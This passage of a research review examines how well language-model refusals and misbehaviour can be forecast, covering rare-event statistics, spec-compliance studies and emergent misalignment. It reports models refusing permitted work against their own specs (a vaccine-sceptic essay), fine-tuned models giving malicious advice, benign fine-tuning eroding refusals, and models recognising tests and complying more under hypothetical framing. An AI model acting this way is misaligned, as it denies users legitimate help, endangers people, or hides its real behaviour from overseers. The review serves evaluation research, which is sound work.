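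√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for p = 0.6 is 4.9 percentage points after 100 answers and 0.49 points after 10,000.

Calling a model unpredictable can therefore mean either that its refusals are random or that forecasters know too little about it. If a model tossed a fair coin to decide whether to refuse each request, no method of predicting individual outcomes could be expected to be right more than half the time, but anyone could forecast with 95% confidence that the model would refuse between 4,900 and 5,100 of the next 10,000 requests. If a model runs at temperature zero on fully reproducible software, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 100%, yet forecasters may do badly if they don't know what makes it refuse.

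The worst-case theorems do not depend on this kind of randomness. The prompts that Ball and colleagues construct would defeat a fast filter even if the model gave the same answer every time. The coin-tossing model, by contrast, is hard to predict even though it involves no difficult computation. Measuring how much answers vary therefore provides no evidence for or against those theorems.

OpenAI has tested whether developers can forecast a model's rate of misbehaviour before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, including disallowed content, which the model should have refused to write. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the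 rate after release.

The forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That partly reflects how much the categories differ in frequency, since a forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are common would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

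### Failures too rare to appear in a test

GPT-5.1 Chat's successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused to score the pseudo-scientific statement in 20 runs. This does not show that its refusal rate is zero. If an outcome has probability f, the chance that it never appears in n independent answers is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an outcome never appears in n sampled answers, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For n = 20, that limit is about 15%.

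The same rule applies to harmful answers. A developer who sees no harmful answers in 1,000 can conclude that the rate is below about 0.3%, but a service that received a million similar requests a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million answers without a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of answers sampled.

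Repeated answers to one request bound the rate for that request alone. One answer to each of n requests drawn at random from a source bounds the average rate for that source, but a few requests from that source may have much higher rates.

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour goes undetected when each request is sampled only once. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, but 74% got at least one harmful answer in the 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. These numbers are very sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

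Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change by giving each harmful answer the weight

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the altered model).

An unsafe answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average over all answers, with safe ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 answers, the method could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000, at which 500 ordinary samples would usually include no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

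### Extrapolating from the tail

Even exact rates for 1,000 test requests leave out the unusual requests that a model may receive among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of those will be. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each test request, the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
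2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of test requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected after release. The score there, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst request.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the points in step 3 fall roughly on a line.

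Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, every further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by another third. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. A behaviour that almost never appears in testing could become fairly likely for some request after release.

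To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

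The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests also measured a substitute for the behaviour of interest. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

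The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' habits change or attackers adapt to the model's answers. The ten highest scores may not be extreme enough to show the shape of the tail, and the method gives no margin of error. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while commercial models receive billions of requests.

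Later work mostly improves the method's inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers its estimates of small probabilities as possible inputs. Angell and colleagues criticise the reliance on one fixed sentence and replace it with their own estimates for each request. They used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were new versions of ones already in the test set. The forecast also covered a set only about twice as large, which made the task much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted.

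Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviors without access to a model's internals, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if 10% of requests draw a long answer, and 10% of similar requests that also draw long answers get a much longer one, the probability of a much longer answer is 1%. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, not to refusals. The prompts were artificial and the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates for real use.

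## Forecasts from training data and written rules

Probes and repeated sampling both require a finished model. A developer planning the next version has only the current model, the rules the new one should follow and the data it will be trained on. Companies that fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) are in the same position.

Many studies of training explain a change after it has happened, which is easier than forecasting it because the researchers already know which change to explain. Most forecasts are about averages, so they are little help in predicting the answer to any one request. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 850 after. A forecast of a five-point drop would be exactly right whether the fine-tuning turned 50 refusals into compliance, or turned 150 refusals into compliance and 100 compliant answers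 into refusals.

### Assuming that the model follows its rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a detailed document on how their models should behave, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. The simplest forecast is that a model will do what its document requires. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how often models follow their documents.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow their own company's written rules, using about 20 test prompts for each rule and each company's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models followed the rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google figure is hard to interpret because the rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw a mixture of good and bad answers.

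In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) looked separately at rules worded as firm requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's firm rules in 0 of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160, or 36%. That version of GPT-4o was 16 months older than the edition of the Model Spec used in the test, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that text. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5, which is newer than the text, still broke the firm rules 32% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Other judges' figures for GPT-4o ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% on a sample of the answers, but they always found it much less obedient than the Claude models.

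These results are of limited use for forecasting refusals. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, the ones most relevant here, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They think models follow such rules more reliably than others, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also excluded answers in which the model declined to engage with the test.

### Where the rules give no forecast

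Even a model that follows its rules perfectly is hard to forecast if those rules conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write more than 400,000 requests that each force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They had twelve models answer the requests, scored how strongly each answer favoured each value from 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

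They then asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Where the five disagreed least with one another, all of them failed on 0.7% of requests. Where they disagreed most, all five failed on 9.7%. (An "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.)

Some of these failures were unavoidable. If a request could serve either research or harm, refusing it conflicts with the principle "assume best intentions", and answering it conflicts with the safety rules. In other cases, the models behaved alike but did not follow the document. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A forecast based on that principle would have been wrong for all five.

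A rule can also permit several kinds of refusal. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges accepted both responses. A forecaster could therefore use the rule to predict the refusal, but not how much help the model would offer with it.

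Forecasters may also read the same rule differently. Any two of the three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. When one model refused to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang and emojis, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that it didn't.

These three studies measured obedience in models that already existed, and none made a forecast. Disagreement between current models could still indicate in advance which requests the rules leave open, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues didn't check whether that disagreement carries over to later models.

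### An effect that nobody wrote down

Training can also change a model in ways that no rule or example describes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report asking a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money. Its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Models without any safety training showed the effect too, so it is not simply a loss of learned refusals. The training that produces the effect does seem to weaken refusal, though. *Data Attribution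 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found that internal features associated with refusal had become less active.

Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), mentions a pre-registered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict experimental results of this kind. This second-hand account gives too little detail to show how wrong the experts were. Even a large error by experts would not show that the effect was impossible to predict.

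### Forecasting a change of character

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one tool for this in 2025, the persona vector. They ran a model with a system prompt telling it to be evil, ran it again with one telling it to be kind, and compared the activations:

v = average activations (evil prompt) − average activations (kind prompt).

This is much like the method for finding the refusal direction. A developer can measure how far a set of training examples lies along v before training on them, and treat a high value as a warning that the model's character will shift. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from an early stage of a model's training still steer the finished model, so developers may be able to use this tool well before the model is complete. It forecasts an average shift in a trait such as evil, and a model that becomes more evil will not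 necessarily become less likely to refuse a particular request.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried a more direct simulation. The researchers averaged a model's activations over the training data, then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations as it answered test questions, before it was trained on that data. They hoped this would shift the model's behavior in the same direction as training would. The table shows their forecasts for Qwen3-14B. The first four datasets contained a hidden preference that screening by people and models had not detected.

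| Training data | What they measured | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden preference for pandas | Naming it as a favourite | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | The same | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | The same | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference for New York | The same | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
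| Harmless instructions, some about safety | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts got the direction right in seven of the eight cases, but the size was often badly wrong. For unsafe answers, the measure closest to refusal, they missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. They also ranked both sets of instructions as more dangerous than both sets of code, when the reverse was true. The method may do even worse in real use, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result instead of choosing one multiple beforehand.

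Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each forecast predicts whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one kind of misconduct by clearly more than harmless training would.

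Leading models predicted poorly when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked how training would affect them scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Predictions improved when a model read the training data and scored how strongly the data encouraged the misconduct in question and how broadly it encouraged misconduct in general. A logistic regression combined those scores with how often that misconduct had emerged in earlier experiments and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The regression reached an AUC of 0.80 on models and datasets not used to fit it, and these models were stronger than any used in the fitting.

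Misconduct rose in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time. A fairer measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Stating 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The forecaster scored 0.134, about a fifth better.

These count as forecasts because they use information available before training. But they predict averages over 200 multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad option more often may not behave worse in conversation. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear improvement in longer simulated conversations.

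Any forecaster that reads the training data only for its meaning will miss some causes of a model's behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could almost immediately undo emergent misalignment, but much of this effect depended on the length of the training responses. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

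### Forecasting which requests will change

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. Two studies have therefore tried to forecast which prompts will be affected.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 prompts from real users that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its activations for each prompt and measured how far these were from the average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

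This is the closest anyone has come to forecasting individual answers from training data, but the correlation of −0.73 makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. It was calculated from averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging removes most of the differences between single prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues also picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results.

The method also failed to predict the effects of changes in wording. When the researchers paraphrased questions or added random tokens to the end, the harmfulness of the answers varied a great deal, and distance predicted almost none of that variation (correlations between −0.23 and +0.07). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but it can only be fitted after the model has been trained.

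*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It found that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the differences between questions in how harmless or well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers were. But the regression needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to forecast its scores on others, so it would save a tester some work but wouldn't help a developer decide whether to train on the data.

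Li, Dai and colleagues also doubt that a change of persona explains emergent misalignment. Models instructed to be evil in a system prompt also gave harmful answers, but these had no consistent relationship to distance from the training data. If the researchers are right, persona vectors may predict reasonably well how much a model will change overall, but not where the change will appear.

### Harmless training and weaker refusals

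Emergent misalignment starts from bad examples, but Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this finding and later work in which 100 harmless examples were enough to do severe damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews the follow-up studies, one of which found the effect in a Llama 2 model trained on school mathematics. Another tried to identify the most damaging harmless examples and picked out those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

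The effect is now well known, and it has persisted in somewhat newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of mathematics made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. A forecaster can therefore expect some weakening from ordinary fine-tuning, and the useful questions now are how much to expect and which examples will cause it.

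*DataShield* (2026) scores each harmless training example by how far it would shift the model's activations towards compliance. To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, then counted how many harmful requests each model answered. In most settings, models trained on the high-scoring examples answered more harmful requests than models trained on examples chosen by competing methods. Because the scores were computed before training, they count as a successful forecast of which data would reduce refusals more on average, but they don't predict the size of the reduction or which requests a model would refuse.

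*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in all 138 fine-tuned models tested, a probe could still detect from the activations whether a request was harmful, even where the model had become less likely to refuse. A developer who relied only on such a probe would have wrongly forecast that those models would refuse as often as before.

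### Tracing a refusal to its examples

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, work at the level of single training examples. They used Llama 3.2 3B and 200 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with ordinary answers. The method has three steps:

1. Split the model's activations into features that people can roughly interpret, such as "violent scene requests", and keep the 75 that differ most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Fit a weighted sum of these features to the logarithm of the probability that the model will begin with "I can't".
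2. Take one small training step on a single example. Measure how this changes the features and the probability of "I can't" across thousands of other requests.
3. Calculate how the 75 weights would change as a result.

The example's influence is the sum of Δw × w over all the features, where w is a feature's weight and Δw is the change in that weight. The example reinforces the model's existing pattern of refusals if the sum is positive and weakens it if the sum is negative.

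Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. Oddly, it also made refusals depend more on features for religious and ethnic groups, and pushed a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

Such findings are only as trustworthy as the weighted sum, which predicts refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. On harmful requests alone, the figures were 67.3% and 62.6%. Its advantage was larger on a set with equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers, at 63.9% against 50%. Explaining how an example changes the sum's weights therefore only loosely explains how it changes the model.

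Habibi and colleagues also tested whether the method could improve a dataset. They flagged examples that mainly affected unrelated features, removed them and retrained the model. The table shows the results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
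| Trained on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Automatic removal improved one of 200 answers. Removal after human review improved nine, mostly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, but the resulting model was still slightly less accurate overall than the model before any fine-tuning. The experiment is a forecast of sorts, since the method predicted that removing certain examples would help, and it did. But the experiment was run only once, and some of the test requests had also been used to select the examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the method with removing the same number of examples at random, which might have worked equally well.

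## How to test a claim of predictability or unpredictability

Many successful forecasts of refusal, including those in the experiment by Habibi and colleagues, lack a comparison with a simple alternative. Supporters of the claim that refusals are unpredictable rarely say what result would count against it.

### Claims that an experiment could contradict

Worst-case theorems and measured success rates don't refute each other, so a claim must state which cases it covers before anyone can test it. Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the attacker it assumes. Forecasting claims need the same details.

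| Claim | Testable form | Contradicted if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's refusals are predictable | On new requests from a stated population, a named forecaster's error score is at least 20% lower than that of the best simple baseline | The improvement is clearly smaller than 20% |
| Nobody can predict whether the answer to a restricted request will be safe | No forecaster who can only send prompts beats the base rate on such requests | One forecaster does |
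| Answers are hard to predict because the best mistake bound is hard to compute | Forecasters do better once they know the bound | They do no better |

The 20% is arbitrary, but the experimenters must choose a figure before they see any results. The second claim is easier to contradict than to confirm, since one forecaster's success is enough to contradict it, while a failure may only mean that the forecaster was poor. If 20 forecasters enter, one may win by luck, so the winner should have to repeat the result on new requests.

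### A study of predictability

The study needs to define its population of requests precisely enough that anyone could draw more from it. "Sensitive requests" is too vague, but "opening messages on 50 listed topics, drawn at random from WildChat" would work. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Public requests like these are a usable but weaker substitute for recent private ones. When Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour after release, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private conversations.

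A random sample will contain few requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Experimenters can't find these by judging harm themselves, since Gondil's "borderline" requests almost never drew refusals. A better method is to run an earlier version of the model five times on several thousand requests and include extra requests that it refused in some runs and answered in others. If these make up 4% of the population but 20% of the test set, estimates for the population should weight each of them by 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 and every other request by 0.96/0.80 = 1.2.

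The experimenters write the labelling rule in advance, including whether a partial refusal counts as a refusal. An automatic judge then labels every answer, and two people who cannot see the forecasts label one answer to each request. Raw agreement between labellers can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of answers, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because most answers were refusals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only (0.891 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62.

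Forecasters submit a probability of refusal for every request before anyone generates an answer. They may use the model's activations but not its output. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasting whether models will answer questions correctly, has the same rule. Freezing the forecasts before anyone looks at the outcomes is a weaker safeguard. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but their forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. They had still registered the hypothesis that their method would beat an assumption of no change, so they had to report that the test did not support it.

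The forecaster should also face conditions that were missing from its training data:

- *New topics.* None of the 50 topics appears in the training data. A smaller set of requests on familiar topics shows how much the change of topic costs.
- *New languages.* Translators put the same requests into languages in which the forecaster has seen no examples.
- *New model versions.* The experimenters freeze the forecaster and score it on the developer's next release.

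*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that testing on future models is practical. On 25 March 2026, its researchers registered their protocol and their rules for which future models would qualify. They then tested six models released after that date, using the first to qualify, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and the other five to check whether the result lasted.

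### What 20,000 answers are worth

If a test has 1,000 requests and the model answers each 20 times, the 20,000 answers contain much less information than one answer to each of 20,000 different requests. Once the model has refused a request for a nerve-agent recipe a few times, another refusal of the same request reveals little about how the model treats other requests.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula for N requests with R answers each:

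variance of the average refusal rate = (B + W/R) / N.

B is the variance across requests of p, a request's true refusal rate. W is the average of p(1 − p) and measures how much answers to the same request vary by chance.

Suppose that 400 requests have a refusal rate of 2%, 400 have a rate of 98% and 200 have a rate of 50%. Then

B = 0.8 × 0.48² = 0.184

W = 0.8 × (0.02 × 0.98) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.066

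standard error = √((0.184 + 0.066/20) / 1,000) = 0.0137, or 1.4 percentage points.

Treating all the answers as independent would give √(0.25 / 20,000), or 0.35 points, which is about four times too small. The correlation between answers to the same request is ρ = B/(B + W) = 0.74, and the variance is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (R − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.74 ≈ 15.

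The 20,000 answers therefore give about as much information as 1,330 independent ones. A correlation of 0.74 is realistic for some tasks, since Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 0.744 for models solving programming problems.

This mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an extreme case that its researchers avoided, in which 5,200 answers came from eight distinct prompts.

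With one answer per request, the standard error in the example would be 1.6 points, so the other 19,000 answers reduce it by only 0.2 points. Using 20,000 different requests, with one answer each, would reduce it to 0.35 points. The repeated answers are useful for estimating each request's own refusal rate. If a request's true rate is 50%, the estimate will fall between 40% and 60% about 74% of the time.

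If the question is only how often the model refuses these particular 1,000 requests, differences between requests no longer add uncertainty. The standard error then falls to √(0.066 / 20,000), or 0.18 points, so the figure of 0.35 is too large. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluators often fail to say whether they mean accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that estimate each source of variation explicitly.

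Requests on the same topic are also related. A forecaster that misjudges one question about lock-picking will probably misjudge others, so the strength of the evidence about new topics depends mainly on how many topics are tested. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections to work. The study therefore uses 50 topics with 20 requests each instead of 10 topics with 100 each.

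### Scoring a stated rate

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. It distinguishes good estimates of a refusal rate from bad ones, which accuracy often does not.

Suppose the model refuses a request 12 times out of 20. One forecaster gave a 60% chance of refusal and another gave 95%. Both predicted refusal, so both have an accuracy of 60%, but their Brier scores differ:

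60% forecast: (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.24

95% forecast: (12 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95²) / 20 = 0.36.

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so exaggerating costs nothing. For a request with refusal rate p and a forecast f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true rate, so a forecaster does best by stating the rate honestly. The first term is the model's own randomness, which limits this score just as it limits point predictions. Experimenters can estimate that term from repeated answers and subtract it, leaving the error that the forecaster could have avoided.

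Brier scores for predictions about different models are hard to compare because they depend on the base rate. A forecaster that always states the base rate scores 0.25 on a model that refuses half of the requests, but 0.01 on a model that refuses 1%. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report a corrected version, devised by Robert Winkler, which gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0 to one that always states the base rate.

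The Brier score is also a poor choice for very rare outcomes, because it gives forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% almost the same score. A logarithmic score separates them better. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) notes that the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a single refusal after a forecast of 0% would make the score infinite. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score for their registered tests, which suited misbehaviour that occurred a few times in 100,000 conversations.

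### Forecasts to beat

In the example with 1,000 requests, the expected Brier scores of some simple forecasts are easy to calculate.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| The base rate, 50% for every request | 0.250 |
| One trial run, stating 100% after a refusal and 0% after compliance | 0.131 |
| One trial run, stating 87% after a refusal and 13% after compliance | 0.114 |
| The exact refusal rate of each request | 0.066 |

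A trial run taken at face value has an expected score of 2p(1 − p), twice that of someone who knows the rate p. The adjusted version does better because 87% is the actual chance, across these requests, that a second answer will be a refusal if the first one was. A probe that scored 0.15 would easily beat the base rate, but running the model once would still be better, so the only reason to use the probe would be that it takes less compute.

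A single trial run can be a hard baseline to beat on real models too. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Another baseline is a general harmfulness classifier that was not trained on the model's answers. The experimenters should use the training requests to convert its harm scores into refusal probabilities. Otherwise it might predict poorly only because its threshold for harm is stricter or more lenient than the model's threshold for refusal.

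The last baseline is another model's forecast. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 model configurations and nine sets of behaviours, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They fixed their claims in advance and kept the test data separate. Models that saw the exact test questions predicted their own rates with an average correlation of 0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead raised the correlation to 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves raised it to 0.35.

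Forecasting from the other models' average measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53 without consulting the model being predicted. Few of these behaviours were refusals, and the correlations measure how well forecasts ranked different situations, so they don't contradict the high accuracies that Gondil reported. But they show why a refusal study should use both other models' refusal rates and the previous version's rates as baselines.

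The experimenters should compare forecasters request by request. Suppose a probe's Brier score is lower than the best baseline's by 0.020 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the 1,000 requests are independent, the standard error is 0.15/√1,000 = 0.0047. If the differences among the 20 requests on each topic have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 and the standard error rises to 0.0066. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is then 0.007 to 0.033, so the probe is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

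### When the model can recognise a test

Even a well-run study may measure behaviour that occurs only in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the standard tests and flagged only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often superficial, such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 open models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. Of 140 framing effects on one set of harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant, and compliance rose by up to 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant effects at the usual 5% threshold, so most of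 the 21 are probably real, though most framings made no clear difference.

Drawing requests from real conversations removes many of the clues that the model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If real users send the same tasks, any that look like tests will also look like tests in ordinary use, so the results still apply. Artificial surroundings are a bigger problem, but a developer can check for them by comparing the refusal rate in the study with the rate for similar requests from users.

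### A study of the mistake-bound argument

Spelda and Stritecky accept that people can test their claim, since people can learn a model's safe responses without computing the Littlestone dimension. A good test would use sets of responses whose dimension is known. The general method for calculating the dimension is so slow that *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* relied on it only up to 16 items, which for intervals means 137 rules. But for some families of rules, a formula gives the dimension.

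Suppose every safe response declines the request and adds suggestions from a fixed list, such as calling a poison helpline. Each suggestion is one item, which Spelda and Stritecky's framework permits because it lets the user choose the set of tokens. Three families of responses have these Littlestone dimensions:

| Suggestions in each response | 4 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
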